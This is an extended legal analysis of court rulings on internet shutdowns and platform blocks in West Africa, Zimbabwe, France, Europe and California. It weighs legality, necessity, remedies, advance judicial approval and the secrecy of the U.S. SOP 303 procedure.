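In August 2017, protesters in Togo began to demand a limit on presidential terms. The government cut off the internet twice, from 5 to 10 and from 19 to 21 September, according to Digital Watch's *ECOWAS*, a news summary. Seven non-governmental organisations and a journalist sued. They said officials had told the operators Togocel and Moov to keep diplomatic and government services running while cutting off everyone else. If so, the operators could cut off some users and not others, which would have mattered to a court deciding whether a milder measure was available.

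In *Amnesty International Togo & Ors v The Togolese Republic* (2020), the ECOWAS Court ruled against Togo solely because it had not identified any law that authorised a shutdown (paragraph 45). Togo did not deny the shutdown. It argued that hate speech and incitement were spreading, that people had already died and that the country risked civil war. The judges accepted that this argument had merit, but they did not decide whether there was an emergency, which the applicants disputed, or whether action against particular posts would have contained it. They called the shutdown a derogation, but the judgment mentions no formal suspension of rights, and their reasoning better fits an ordinary limit on a right.

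The Nigerian case concerned a block on one platform, Twitter. On 2 June 2021, Twitter deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari that it considered abusive. Nigeria then banned Twitter from 5 June 2021 until 13 January 2022, according to SaharaReporters (2022). The information minister said people were persistently using the platform in ways that could undermine Nigeria's "corporate existence", according to *Nigerian Twitter Ban Declared Unlawful* (2022) by EFF, an American digital rights organisation that had applied to make submissions in the case.

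In court the government argued more specifically that a separatist leader responsible for attacks on soldiers and police was using Twitter, and that the platform's founder was believed to have sponsored the #EndSARS protests, during which violence had broken out. It also raised a preliminary objection, quoted in National Daily's *Twitter FG challenges ECOWAS court ruling dismisses grounds for restraining order*, that users still had their accounts and that free expression was "completely different from freedom of reach". This distinction is weak because users who cannot access their accounts cannot use them to speak to anyone.

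The judges rejected the government's case on the same ground as Togo's. They found that Nigeria had cited neither a statute nor a court order authorising the suspension (paragraphs 74 to 76, quoted in Chima's digest, *SERAP & Ors. v Federal Republic of Nigeria*). The government had to prove that such a law existed, and its failure to do so decided the case. The judges therefore did not test the argument about the separatist leader. That argument was well suited to a necessity test, because Nigeria could have tried to restrict or prosecute him instead of cutting off millions of people who had nothing to do with him.

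The Court has since stated the duty more generally. In a case about a journalist whose phone police seized at a protest, it held that authorities who restrict expression must disclose the specific legal provisions that give them that power, Media Rights Agenda's *ECOWAS Court Declares Internet Access a Right* reports.

A government that loses on legality can fix the defect by passing a statute that permits shutdowns. The Togolese applicants foresaw this and asked the Court to condemn a draft cybercrime law that, they said, would let the government cut off the internet whenever it wished. The judges refused without giving reasons, but they ordered Togo to adopt laws and safeguards that meet international standards on free expression. A statute granting an unlimited power would breach that order, though someone would probably have to bring a new case to establish that.

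### From legality to necessity

The ECOWAS Court's ruling in *Association des Blogueurs de Guinee and 3 others v. State of Guinea* (2023) makes it harder for a government to justify a shutdown with a token statute. The court held that a law must be public, be precise enough for people to regulate their behaviour by it, and contain safeguards against unlimited official discretion (paragraph 54). A statute that merely let a minister suspend the internet in the public interest would fail this test. This stricter form of legality overlaps with necessity, because a law that lets officials act only against defined dangers also rules out some needless shutdowns.

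The case arose from a constitutional referendum in March 2020 and the presidential election that followed on 18 October, in which President Alpha Condé sought a third term. Four Guinean organisations said the government had blocked social media from 20 to 23 March, disrupted the internet from the evening of the election, and cut it off completely from 23 to 27 October. They said Facebook remained blocked until December. They relied partly on NetBlocks, which monitors internet access and had measured a fall in national connectivity to 9% of normal.

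Guinea never filed a defence, and the Court gave judgment by default. It found that no law had authorised the restrictions and that Guinea had not stated any aim. The judges added that the shutdown would have been disproportionate even with a legitimate aim, because it made communication almost impossible and cut off internet access for all users (paragraph 58).

Nobody had contested that last point. The judges listed four questions from an earlier African case: whether there were sufficient reasons for the measure, whether a less strict solution existed, whether the decision-making procedure was fair, and whether there were safeguards against abuse. They concluded that the answers would remain unknown because Guinea had not responded (paragraph 60). The judgment is therefore useful for stating the test but gives little guidance on how a court should apply it to contested facts.

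Senegal contested the facts in a case brought in September 2023 by ASUTIC, an association of technology users, and its president, Ndiaga Gueye. On 1 June 2023, a court had convicted the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko, and some of the protests that followed turned violent. The interior ministry told operators to suspend mobile internet access to stop the spread of "hateful and subversive messages". The government announced a partial restoration on 6 June, but some platforms remained slow or blocked. It ordered a second shutdown on 31 July, when the authorities arrested Sonko and dissolved his party.

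According to Olatayo's *A Review of L’Association des Utilisateurs des Technologies de l’Information*, Senegal relied on its Electronic Communications Code and other legislation, which it said gave the executive broad emergency powers over networks. It said intelligence showed that people were using social media to organise violence. It also argued that the measures were short and limited to certain areas, and that fixed lines and traditional media still worked. The applicants replied that the shutdowns had in effect covered the whole country, and that officials could have removed unlawful posts, acted against particular accounts, restricted service only where there was unrest, or prosecuted people who incited violence.

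The judges found against Senegal at three steps.

1. On legality, they held that general references to public order in the legislation did not clearly authorise a blanket suspension of mobile internet or a block on whole platforms.
2. On the aim, they accepted that public order can justify restrictions, but Senegal had given no specific examples of the messages it feared and no analysis of the risk.
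3. On necessity, they held that Senegal had not shown that it had considered or tried less intrusive measures. They mentioned several of the options that the applicants had proposed, along with measures supervised by a judge.

The finding on necessity goes further than anything in the Togolese or Nigerian cases, but it still depends on the burden of proof. According to Olatayo, the judges treated the milder measures as possible ways to deal with the danger. They did not have to decide how well any of them would have worked, because Senegal had produced no evidence that they would fail. If a government produced records showing that a platform took two days to remove calls to burn down a particular building, the Court would have to decide how effective an alternative must be. The German and Canadian courts differ on that question.

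Media Defence, a legal organisation that supports journalists, helped to file a second suit with the Court over the 2023 shutdowns, and the case may still be pending. *Lawsuit Challenges Senegal's Internet Shutdowns* (Ranjan, 2024) reports that the applicants, the pan-African civil society organisation AfricTivistes and two Senegalese journalists, too relied on the rights to work and to free expression.

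### The right to work

In its May 2025 judgment, the Court held that the shutdowns had also violated Gueye's right to work, which the African Charter and the UN covenant on economic and social rights protect. He said he had lost jobs, missed deadlines and been unable to deliver digital projects without a connection. Senegal answered that the wider unrest had caused these losses, not anything the state had done. The judges rejected this, reasoning that an IT consultant relies mainly on the internet to work, so a government that arbitrarily shuts it off interferes directly with his livelihood.

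This matters for people who would struggle to show they were victims of censorship. A market trader who takes payments by phone may have no political opinion to publish, but she loses a day's sales when the network goes down. The Togolese applicants had also said that the 2017 shutdown stopped them working. The Court relied on this when it decided they could sue, but the only violation it found was of free expression. India's Supreme Court took a similar step in Anuradha Bhasin when it held that the constitution protects trade carried on over the internet.

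The ruling helps fewer people than its principle could. Olatayo notes that the judges focused on one professional's documented losses, and that informal workers rarely have contracts or invoices to produce. An association cannot easily claim for them either. According to the Court's own summary, reposted in the Internet Society's *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression*, ASUTIC could sue over free expression and access to information, but its claim on the right to work was inadmissible. The judges reasoned that this right belongs to people who perform labour. The trader would therefore have to bring her own case, which would cost far more than a day's sales.

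The claim about peaceful assembly failed because Gueye cited the right without giving evidence of how the shutdown had hindered any particular gathering. This gap is surprising in a case about protests, and a single organiser could have filled it by testifying that people did not know where to meet.

### The wrong official

Zimbabwe's High Court decided a shutdown case in January 2019 without ruling on the right to free expression. On 12 January, the president announced a 150% rise in fuel prices. Protests broke out, and the government shut down the internet on 14 January, according to RFK Human Rights' *Zimbabwe Lawyers for Human Rights and Media Institute of Southern Africa*. The two organisations in that title urgently asked the court to suspend the minister's warrant and order the operators to resume service.

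On 21 January, Justice Owen Tagu ruled that Owen Ncube, the minister of state responsible for national security, had no authority to issue directives under the Interception of Communications Act, so his shutdown directives had no effect. MISA Zimbabwe, one of the applicants, reported the ruling in *High Court sets aside internet shutdown directives* (2019). The applicants' lawyer, David Halimana, said the mobile operators now had to give all their subscribers full access immediately.

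The lawyers had chosen this ground deliberately. *Litigators target national internet shutdowns* (Verbruggen, 2020) reports that Kuda Hove, who worked on the case, was disappointed that the ruling did not mention human rights. But he and his colleagues were convinced that the High Court would delay if they based the challenge on free expression. They accepted a narrower precedent to get a quick decision, which was sensible because their clients were offline at the time.

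The drawback is that another official may be able to give the same order. Halimana himself said that only the president had the power to order a shutdown (reported in Nation's *Zimbabwe court rules against internet shutdown over demos*). On that view, the government could have lawfully repeated the shutdown if the president had ordered it. Even so, the Zimbabwean court decided the applicants' objection, whereas India's Supreme Court left a very similar one open in Anuradha Bhasin.

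The Asian rulings have also depended largely on what national law permits. On 3 June 2020, the Jakarta State Administrative Court held that Indonesia's 2019 shutdowns in Papua and West Papua had violated the country's law (Access Now, 2020). The following year, Indonesia's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the statutory power to cut off access. In Pakistan, the Islamabad High Court ruled in 2018 against government orders suspending mobile service on security grounds, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2020.

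### Cases that governments won

Before the ECOWAS Court ruled on the Twitter ban, a Nigerian court dismissed a related claim by the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian rights group, against the national broadcasting regulator. Justice Egwuatu gave two reasons, according to OpenLife, a Nigerian news site. First, free expression under section 39 of Nigeria's constitution is not absolute, since section 45(1) allows limits for purposes such as defence, public safety, public health and public morality. Second, the media houses on whose behalf SERAP claimed to sue had not themselves complained.

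The first reason establishes only that a government may sometimes restrict speech for public safety, which nobody seriously disputes. It does not show that this restriction had a legal basis or was needed. Section 45(1) protects only a "law that is reasonably justifiable in a democratic society", so the judge needed to identify the law and then consider whether it was justifiable.

The second reason is stronger. Courts generally want to hear from the people affected, partly because an outsider may not know what they lost or what they want. But broadcasters who depend on a regulator for their licences may have other reasons to keep quiet. If only they could sue, the regulator would be least likely to face a challenge when broadcasters feared it most. The ECOWAS Court avoids part of this problem by accepting that an organisation has its own right to free expression.

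Benin won a case over an internet shutdown at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights court, without filing anything on the merits. The internet was off nationwide when people in Benin woke on 28 April 2019, the day of legislative elections in which only two pro-government parties took part. Three citizens applied to the court in March 2021 without a lawyer. Benin responded to their request for interim measures, which the judges refused a year later.

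In *Landry Angelo Adelakoun and Others v. Republic of Benin* (2023), the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights declared the application inadmissible because the three applicants had not first gone to Benin's Constitutional Court. They had asked for an exemption, arguing that the Constitutional Court was habitually slow and lacked independence. The judges replied that national law gives that court eight days to decide human rights complaints, that they presume judges to be impartial, and that the applicants had made general statements without evidence (paragraphs 39 to 41).

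The African Court's reasoning is conventional. Requiring people to go to national courts first gives a state the chance to correct its own mistakes, and an eight-day procedure would be far quicker than the 32 months the African Court took. But eight days is the period set by statute, and the judgment cites no record of how long real cases took. The choice of court also affected the outcome. Guinea and Benin both declined to defend their shutdowns, but Guinea lost because the ECOWAS Court could go straight to the merits, whereas the African Court had to check for itself whether the applicants had used their remedies at home. Benin also belongs to ECOWAS, so the three citizens might have had a ruling on the shutdown if they had applied to the ECOWAS Court.

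### What the successful applicants received

Togo had to pay each applicant 2,000,000 CFA francs (about €3,050), or about €24,400 in total. That was less than 2% of the $1.8 million that the applicants had estimated as the shutdown's maximum cost to the economy. *ECOWAS Court Rules Senegal’s 2023 Internet Shutdowns Violated Human Rights*, a report in the Gambia Journal, gives much smaller sums for the Senegalese case. ASUTIC and Gueye each received 250,000 CFA francs for the violation of free expression and access to information, and Gueye received another 250,000 for the violation of his right to work, for a total of about €1,140. The applicants had cited estimates that the shutdowns cost Senegal billions of CFA francs a day, and one billion is more than 1,300 times the total award.

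The Nigerian applicants asked for 500 million naira and received nothing. One of them, Malcolm Omirhobo, swore that he lost access to his Twitter account, but the judges held that he had not proved any actual harm from this. Other people who wanted to join the case failed for the same reason. In the Guinean case, the judges said the applicants deserved compensation but refused it because the applicants had not stated an amount.

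That refusal is hard to reconcile with the Togolese case. The applicants there, too, had said only that they would specify their reparations later, yet the Court awarded them two million francs each. Future applicants would be safer claiming a definite sum and attaching invoices, cancelled contracts or records of missed payments.

Even generous awards to named applicants would do little to deter a government, because nearly everyone who lost service is not a party to the case. If a court ordered a state to credit each of a million subscribers with 1,000 CFA francs (about €1.50), the bill would be one billion francs, more than 60 times what Togo had to pay. Operators already know who their subscribers are, so they could apply the credit automatically. None of the four ECOWAS judgments contains such an order.

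The Court's orders about future conduct matter more than the money. It told all four states not to repeat the violation, and it told Senegal to bring its law into line with its international obligations and report back. The pending lawsuits did not stop two of the states from restricting the internet again before the Court had issued any order against them. Guinea blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram and TikTok in May 2023, ahead of planned demonstrations, and Senegal cut mobile data nationwide in February 2024 after it postponed a presidential election, as Toussi recounts in an article for CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation.

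States do not always comply with court orders. During the Twitter ban, Techpoint Africa, a technology news outlet, pointed out that Nigeria had still not implemented an ECOWAS judgment from 2010. The ECOWAS Court cannot force a member state to act. A ruling may still give operators a reason to question the next shutdown instruction, and it gives local lawyers an authority to cite before national judges, who can order an operator to reconnect its customers.

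### Orders that arrive in time

In the Nigerian case, the ECOWAS Court ordered the government to lift its suspension of Twitter six months after the government had already done so. A court can avoid such a delay by making an interim order, which it does before it has heard the whole case. JURIST's *ECOWAS court orders Nigeria to stop prosecuting Twitter users* (2021) reports that the court made one under Article 79 of its rules of procedure in June 2021, within weeks of the ban's start. CPJ's *West Africa court orders Nigeria to refrain from sanctioning media* (2021) reports that the court left the ban in place but ordered Nigeria not to punish media houses or citizens for using Twitter until the case was over.

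If the government obeyed the order, the compromise protected people who could reach Twitter through a virtual private network. They had risked a criminal charge, because the attorney general had said that prosecuting users would deter others. Anyone without such software remained cut off for another six months or more.

How a claimant frames the request determines who regains access. In June 2019, a Sudanese court ordered an operator to restore internet access to a lawyer who had sued over the shutdown that followed the killing of protesters in Khartoum. The order covered only him because he had sued on his own behalf. Later orders, including one in November 2021 after a military coup, covered subscribers generally. An operator that can reconnect one customer can presumably reconnect others, which weakens any claim that a shutdown must affect everyone or no one.

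Kenya's High Court went further in May 2025 with an interim order that barred the authorities from interfering with internet access while a case about earlier disruptions continued. Such an order applies before the next shutdown begins. Without one, if officials cut the network the night before an election, service may return before a lawyer can file a petition and get a hearing, and the government can then call the case pointless. If a judge has already forbidden shutdowns without the court's permission, officials must present their evidence before cutting the network, while everyone is still online.

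The main objection to prohibiting shutdowns in advance is that the judge cannot know what danger will arise. A flat prohibition would rule out even a brief shutdown in the area around a bomb. The order should therefore let the government apply to a judge at any hour for a defined exception, and require it to state the area, the duration and the milder measures it has considered. A judge deciding in the middle of the night would probably defer to the police more than one with three years to consider the case. But the government would have to commit to an account of the danger before anyone lost service, and a court could later compare that account with what happened.

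An advance court order also works better if it names the operators. Officials determined to cut the network might ignore a judge, but the order gives a company a lawful reason to refuse if a minister calls to demand a shutdown. Its staff may still give way if soldiers are in the control room.

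## When can an emergency block be lawful, and who must approve it?

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled in 2025 that a prime minister may block an entire social network in an emergency even if no statute provides for it, but only until officials can put a narrower measure in place. No judge has to approve the block first. In California, a public agency needs a judge's order before it cuts off phone service, unless lives are in immediate danger, in which case it can act first but must apply for an order within hours. The American federal government has its own procedure for shutting down mobile networks and keeps most of it secret.

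### TikTok in New Caledonia

Riots broke out on 13 May 2024 in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a proposed constitutional change to who could vote in its elections. Several people died over the next two days, prisoners in Nouméa mutinied, and rioters attacked people who tried to cross their roadblocks. On 14 May the prime minister decided to block TikTok throughout the territory. The block lasted from 15 to 29 May, according to the Conseil d'État's *Décision du 1er avril 2025* (2025).

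The applicants had no published order to challenge. The application by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association (*Requête introductive d'instance*, 2024), could only describe a decision apparently taken on 14 May. In a preliminary ruling that September, the Conseil d'État (2024) likewise described the decision as "revealed" on 15 May, when the prime minister asked the territory's post and telecommunications office, which ran the only mobile operator, to carry it out.

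A 1955 French law on states of emergency lets the interior minister block online services that incite or glorify terrorism. The government declared a state of emergency on 15 May but did not use this power, because terrorism was not its reason for the block. The prime minister relied instead on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that judges developed during the First World War. Paragraphs 2, 4 and 7 of the 2025 decision set the conditions for using the doctrine against an online service.

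1. Events must seriously obstruct the public authorities, immediately endanger people's health or access to essential services, or damage public order with particular gravity.
2. Neither ordinary law nor any emergency statute offers a measure that would meet the need.
3. The block is indispensable in the circumstances at the date of the decision.
4. No technical means is immediately available that would interfere less with people's rights.
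5. A complete block is provisional, and lasts no longer than officials need to look for a less intrusive measure and put it into effect.

The fifth condition matters most in practice because it limits the block to the time needed to find an alternative, so the block might have to end while the riots continue. For example, if TikTok could switch off live video in the territory after four days, and this dealt with the danger, the government would then have to restore the rest of the service. The condition also addresses an argument that troubled the Indian Supreme Court in Anuradha Bhasin, where the state said it lacked the technology for selective access. Under the French rule, a government without that technology could keep the full block only for as long as it needed to find it.

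The judges accepted most of the prime minister's case. People had used TikTok to spread calls to violence, and its algorithms carried them quickly to other users. He could lawfully have interrupted the service for a fixed, provisional period, with no other technical means immediately available (paragraph 10). But his order had no end date and was to last as long as the disorder did, even if a narrower measure became possible, such as disabling some of TikTok's functions with the company's help. The judges therefore found the block disproportionate and annulled it.

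The prime minister lost because of the terms of his order. If he had blocked TikTok for 72 hours, told officials to ask the company what it could disable, and required a fresh decision at the end, the block would probably have been lawful for those three days. It is less clear whether he could have justified the full two weeks. That would depend on how hard officials had looked for a narrower measure, and the decision mentions no approach to the company.

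La Quadrature du Net's more basic objection was that no statute authorised the block, although the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN covenant on civil and political rights require restrictions on speech to have a basis in law. The judges answered that their case law on exceptional circumstances was well established, and therefore foreseeable enough to count as a basis in law (paragraph 9). *Without a law*, a German news report from heise online, criticises this answer.

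Judge-made rules can be law, but these gave people very little guidance. In April 2024, the French doctrine allowed the government to take any measure indispensable in a grave crisis, but it included nothing about social networks or the length of a block. The ECOWAS Court told Guinea that a law must be precise enough to guide people's behaviour and must limit officials' discretion. The French doctrine probably did not meet that standard in 2024. It comes closer now because the 2025 decision supplies some of the missing detail. The doctrine also lets a prime minister go beyond the 1955 law, in which parliament limited blocking to terrorist content.

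The court annulled the TikTok block more than ten months after it was ordered, too late to help the app's users. The Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia* explains that, while the block was in force, the court's urgent applications judge refused to suspend it because the applicants had not shown that it had immediate and concrete consequences for them. The requirement to show urgency fits these cases poorly, because a block may do modest harm to each of many thousands of people, none of whom can show an emergency of their own.

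### Harm to people who are not the target

In *Case of Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention, ruled on a block that affected people with no connection to the offending content. On 23 June 2009, a criminal court in the city of Denizli ordered a block on a website because its owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. Google Sites hosted the website along with many others. The telecommunications directorate told the Denizli court that it could block the website only by blocking all of Google Sites, and the next day the court changed its order to allow this.

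Ahmet Yıldırım published his academic work on the same service. He asked the court to block only the offending address, but the court refused, citing the directorate's advice. Under Turkish law, the block should have ended automatically if prosecutors dropped the case. Yıldırım understood that they had dropped it in March 2011, but he still could not reach his own site 13 months later.

The Strasbourg judges did not rule out blocking a website before a trial. According to Inimõigustegiid's *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey*, a summary in an Estonian guide to human rights, they required a legal framework that tightly controls the scope of a block and provides effective judicial review. The Denizli court had accepted the directorate's opinion without checking whether a less severe measure was available. According to IRIS Merlin, a Council of Europe database on media law, the court should also have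 considered how much lawful information the block would cut off.

In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), Russia's drug control service had ordered a block on "The Rastaman Tales", a collection of folk stories about cannabis. An American company hosted that site and many others at one network address, including Kharitonov's news site about electronic publishing. Blocking the shared address took his site offline in Russia from December 2012 until, according to the government, 22 March 2013. Kharitonov said that by October 2017 Russia was blocking more than 3.9 million lawful sites in this way.

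Russia argued that the regulator had warned the hosting company first, and that other site owners could check an online register to see whether they were blocked. The Russian courts considered only whether the regulator had acted within its powers, not how the block had affected Kharitonov. The European Court of Human Rights found violations of the rights to free expression and an effective remedy. Russian law did not require anyone to assess collateral harm before a block. No court or other independent body had approved this one, and the law gave owners like Kharitonov no notice of the decision or access to it. Russia did not produce the blocking order even for the European Court.

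The European Court of Human Rights decided four Russian blocking cases together. Inforrm's *Case Law Strasbourg Four Russian cases on internet blocking* (2020) distinguishes collateral blocking, as in Kharitonov's case, from "excessive" blocking, where the authorities block a whole site because of one page or file. The New Caledonia block was closer to excessive blocking, because the government blocked all of TikTok to stop some of its videos.

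Neither Yıldırım's case nor Kharitonov's involved riots or a bomb, so the judges did not have to consider urgency. But their reasoning about collateral harm applies even more strongly to a network shutdown, where nearly everyone affected is a bystander. Before ordering a shutdown in the invented town described earlier, the home secretary would have to record that 150,000 people would lose mobile internet and estimate how many relied on it for payments, work or medical help. The judgments set no limit on acceptable collateral harm, so she could complete this assessment honestly and still order the shutdown, but a court could then review her assessment.

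### California's rule that a judge decides first

In July 2011 a police officer for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a San Francisco-area rail operator, shot dead a homeless man named Charles Hill. Protesters disrupted several stations, but nobody was injured. When a second protest was planned for August, BART officials cut off mobile service inside four stations for three hours, according to EPIC, an American privacy organisation. They did not need a phone company's help because BART supplied the underground signal itself, according to a press report that Verrilli, Mizer and colleagues cite in *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, the federal government's filing in a later case.

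California once had a looser practice. According to the Supreme Court of California, San Francisco's police chief wrote to a telephone company in 1961 asking it to disconnect a club that sold horse-racing predictions, and a state rule required the company to comply with such a request. The chief suspected illegal bookmaking, but both sides later agreed that selling predictions broke no state or local law.

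After the BART shutdown, California passed section 7908 of its Public Utilities Code, which Public.Law reproduces. It barred government bodies, and companies acting at their request, from interrupting phone service to protect public safety or prevent illegal use unless a judge had signed an order first. The judge had to make three findings:

- There was probable cause to believe that the service "is being or will be used for an unlawful purpose" or to help someone break the law.
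- Without immediate action there would be "serious, direct, and immediate danger to public safety, health, or welfare".
- The interruption was "narrowly tailored to prevent unlawful infringement of speech" or a breach of other rights.

An agency could act without a court order only if there was "immediate danger of death or great bodily injury" and too little time to reach a judge. It then had to apply for an order within six hours of the start of the interruption. If that was impossible, it had to apply at the first reasonable opportunity, and no later than 24 hours after the interruption began, with a sworn explanation of the delay. It also had to post a conspicuous notice of the application on its website, unless the emergency justified withholding the notice.

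The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) repealed section 7908 and moved its rules, with additions, to the Penal Code, starting at section 11470. FindLaw still listed the required findings there in January 2026. The time limits are the same, but the judge must now also find that the interruption would leave people "ample alternative means of communication". The agency's chief executive or a deputy must swear to the application and state that the agency has considered the disadvantages, including any disruption of emergency calls. Anyone who loses service can ask a court to restore it.

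BART would have struggled to meet these conditions. Officials knew of the protest in advance, so they had time to find a judge. They might have shown probable cause that protesters would use their phones to organise a disruption of the trains. But nobody had been hurt at the first protest, which would have made an immediate danger harder to show. The cut also stopped everyone on the platforms, protesters or not, from calling or texting.

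The current act has gaps. It covers only services that connect to the public telephone network and must provide access to 911, the American emergency number, so a state agency could ask for a block on TikTok without meeting the act's conditions. It sets no maximum length for a block, and the judge may either fix a period or let the agency decide when the danger has passed. The judge may rule after hearing only the agency. While the state was still considering legislation, CDT, an American digital rights organisation, and two other civil liberties groups argued that the proposed law did not satisfy the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, and that cutting wireless service in an emergency was likely to do more harm than good.

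In California, a judge's order permits an area-wide shutdown but does not require one. The agency must first send the order to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which decides whether to ask the federal government to authorise the shutdown and carry it out.

### The federal procedure that stayed secret

The federal procedure grew out of a badly handled shutdown. After the July 2005 bombings of London's transport system, American authorities feared similar attacks and cut mobile service in four road tunnels leading to and from New York City without warning the operators or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by the presidential telecommunications advisory committee NSTAC, says this created disorder just when people most needed the network.

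In March 2006 federal officials approved Standard Operating Procedure 303, known as SOP 303. NSTAC describes how it works.

1. A state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's deputy, or the operations centre of the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides to request a shutdown. It can cover one tunnel or an entire metropolitan area.
2. A federal coordinating centre authenticates the request, so that an impostor cannot shut the network down.
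3. The centre puts a "series of questions" to the requester to determine whether the shutdown is necessary.
4. The centre notifies the operators in the area. It follows a similar process to restore service.

Authentication and a single point of contact would have prevented much of the confusion of 2005. But NSTAC's account mentions no judge, no time limit and no statute empowering these officials to order a shutdown. The centre asks whether a shutdown is necessary, but it is unclear from the account what answers would satisfy it.

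EPIC asked for the full text and the questions in July 2012. DHS first replied that it could find no records. After EPIC sued, DHS produced a copy with everything blacked out except a few headings. A federal district court ordered DHS to release the document in November 2013, but the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reversed that order in February 2015.

The case depended on how to read an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of any individual". The district court had required DHS to identify the people at risk with some specificity. The appeals judges held that "any individual" includes anyone near an unexploded bomb, even if nobody can name them in advance. DHS could therefore withhold "much, if not all" of SOP 303, according to the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy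 Info. Center v. DHS* (2015). DHS released a somewhat fuller version that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016.

The D.C. Circuit ruled on access to a document, not on whether a shutdown under SOP 303 would be lawful. It also did not decide whether the danger from disclosure outweighed the public's interest in knowing the rules, a comparison the exemption does not call for. Verrilli and colleagues told the Supreme Court that the exemption applies once an agency shows a reasonable expectation of danger.

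### The systems side by side

The European row gives the standards that national rules must meet, since the European Court does not approve blocks itself.

| System | Who decides | Proof required | Maximum length | Publication | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, without a statute | Prime minister | Grave crisis; no adequate legal power; no narrower technical means at hand | The time needed to find and apply a narrower measure | No requirement in the 2025 decision | Administrative court, after the order |
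| European Court's case law | Left to national law | Assessment of collateral harm; check for milder measures | None fixed | Notice to affected third parties and access to the decision | A court that examines the block's effects |
| California | Judge; the agency alone if lives are in immediate danger | Probable cause of unlawful use; immediate danger; narrow tailoring; other means of communication | None fixed | Web notice after an emergency cut, with an exception | Judge beforehand, or an application within 6 to 24 hours |
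| SOP 303 | State homeland security adviser or DHS | Answers to a series of questions | None in NSTAC's account | Most of the procedure withheld | None in NSTAC's account |
| India | Home secretary | Written reasons; no other reasonable means | 15 days for each order, renewable | Every order, with no deadline | High Court if someone sues; a committee of officials within five days |

Anyone can check whether a block has exceeded India's 15-day limit, but officials can use all 15 days and then renew. The French limit requires a block to end as soon as a narrower measure would work, though only the government and the platform know when that is. A statute could combine the two by making each order lapse on a fixed date and allowing renewal only if officials publish what alternatives they tried in the meantime.

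### Speed against a judge's approval

Many shutdowns are decided early enough for a judge to review them first, even though officials often defend them as emergencies. BART knew about the protest beforehand. Delhi's home secretary acted the evening before the October 2026 protest. In New Caledonia, a day passed between the prime minister's decision and the start of the block, during which the government convened the council of ministers and declared a state of emergency. A judge on call could have read an application in a few hours.

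When a phone call might set off a bomb, people could die while the police wait for a judge's approval. California's exception handles this well by letting the police cut the signal at once and requiring them to give a judge their reasons within six hours, or 24 at most. Turkey's law on blocking websites was similar at the time of Yıldırım's case. A prosecutor could act alone when delay would be harmful, but had to go to a judge within 24 hours, and the judge had another 24 to decide. If the judge refused, the prosecutor had to lift the block immediately. California's act does not specify what follows a refusal, though its general ban on interruptions would presumably apply again.

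Officials could treat every case as urgent and restore service before a judge rules. A three-hour shutdown like BART's would be over before the six-hour deadline. The agency would still have to apply and file sworn reasons, even after restoring service. But the act has no procedure for declaring a finished shutdown unlawful, and no specific penalty for an agency that never applies. A legislature copying the act should add both.

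A judge's approval does not guarantee scrutiny. The Denizli court approved the original block on one site and, a day later, a block on all of Google Sites. A judge who hears only from the authorities and knows less about networks than they do will tend to believe them when they say nothing narrower is possible. California's sworn application helps because it commits the agency to particular facts. It would help more if the agency had to estimate how many bystanders would lose service, as the ruling in Kharitonov's case suggests, and if an independent engineer or a lawyer for the absent users could respond to the application.

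Even with these weaknesses, advance approval is better than the French arrangement for any shutdown that officials can plan a day ahead. A judge who reviews an order ten months later may reason more carefully, but the ruling can't restore the access users lost. Advance approval also shifts the burden to the agency, which under California's rule must persuade a judge before it cuts the network. In New Caledonia, users had to prove urgency while the block was already in force.

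### Publication against security

DHS said it kept SOP 303 secret because someone planning to set off a bomb by phone might otherwise find a way around the shutdown, or might impersonate an official and have the network switched back on. The second danger is serious enough to justify hiding the passwords, call-back numbers and names that the coordinating centre uses to verify a request.

Security concerns do not justify hiding the legal conditions for a shutdown. A bomber gains nothing useful from knowing that a shutdown lapses after six hours unless a judge extends it, or that officials must first consider disabling a single number. Disclosing the questions that the centre asks is harder to justify, because they might reveal what kind of intelligence triggers a shutdown. DHS could publish the standard that the answers must meet and withhold the questions. California's public statute sets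 out the required findings and deadlines without disclosing how an operator checks that a caller is really from the police.

Keeping the rules secret also does more damage than keeping one order secret. A court can still review an order that the police publish a few hours late, but if the conditions for a shutdown are secret, people who lose service cannot tell whether officials followed them. A secret procedure could not by itself satisfy the legality requirement in the European Convention or the UN covenant, even if American disclosure law permits the secrecy.

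California's approach to individual orders is a reasonable compromise. An order must be published at once unless the emergency itself justifies withholding it. The weakness is that the act does not say when the withholding must end. In New Caledonia, the government had no comparable reason to withhold its order, since TikTok's users could see that the app had stopped working. The text would have shown them in May 2024 that the block had no end date, which the judges noticed in 2025.

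## Do shutdowns achieve the aims given for them?

There is little evidence that shutdowns prevent violence. In the most careful comparison of Indian shutdowns, which is still a draft, places where the internet was cut had more riots than similar places that stayed online. A shutdown in Myanmar reduced demonstrations for some months, but stopping peaceful protest is not a legitimate aim. None of the research tests whether cutting access for a few hours can stop a particular attack, which is the strongest case for a shutdown. Exam shutdowns have a narrower purpose, and can prevent only some kinds of cheating. Courts seldom ask for proof that a shutdown works, because the suitability test requires only that a measure could reasonably further its aim.

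### How to tell whether a shutdown worked

Governments tend to cut service when they already expect violence. A simple comparison will therefore show more violence in the places and weeks with a shutdown, even if the shutdown prevented some. This selection problem affects nearly all the research.

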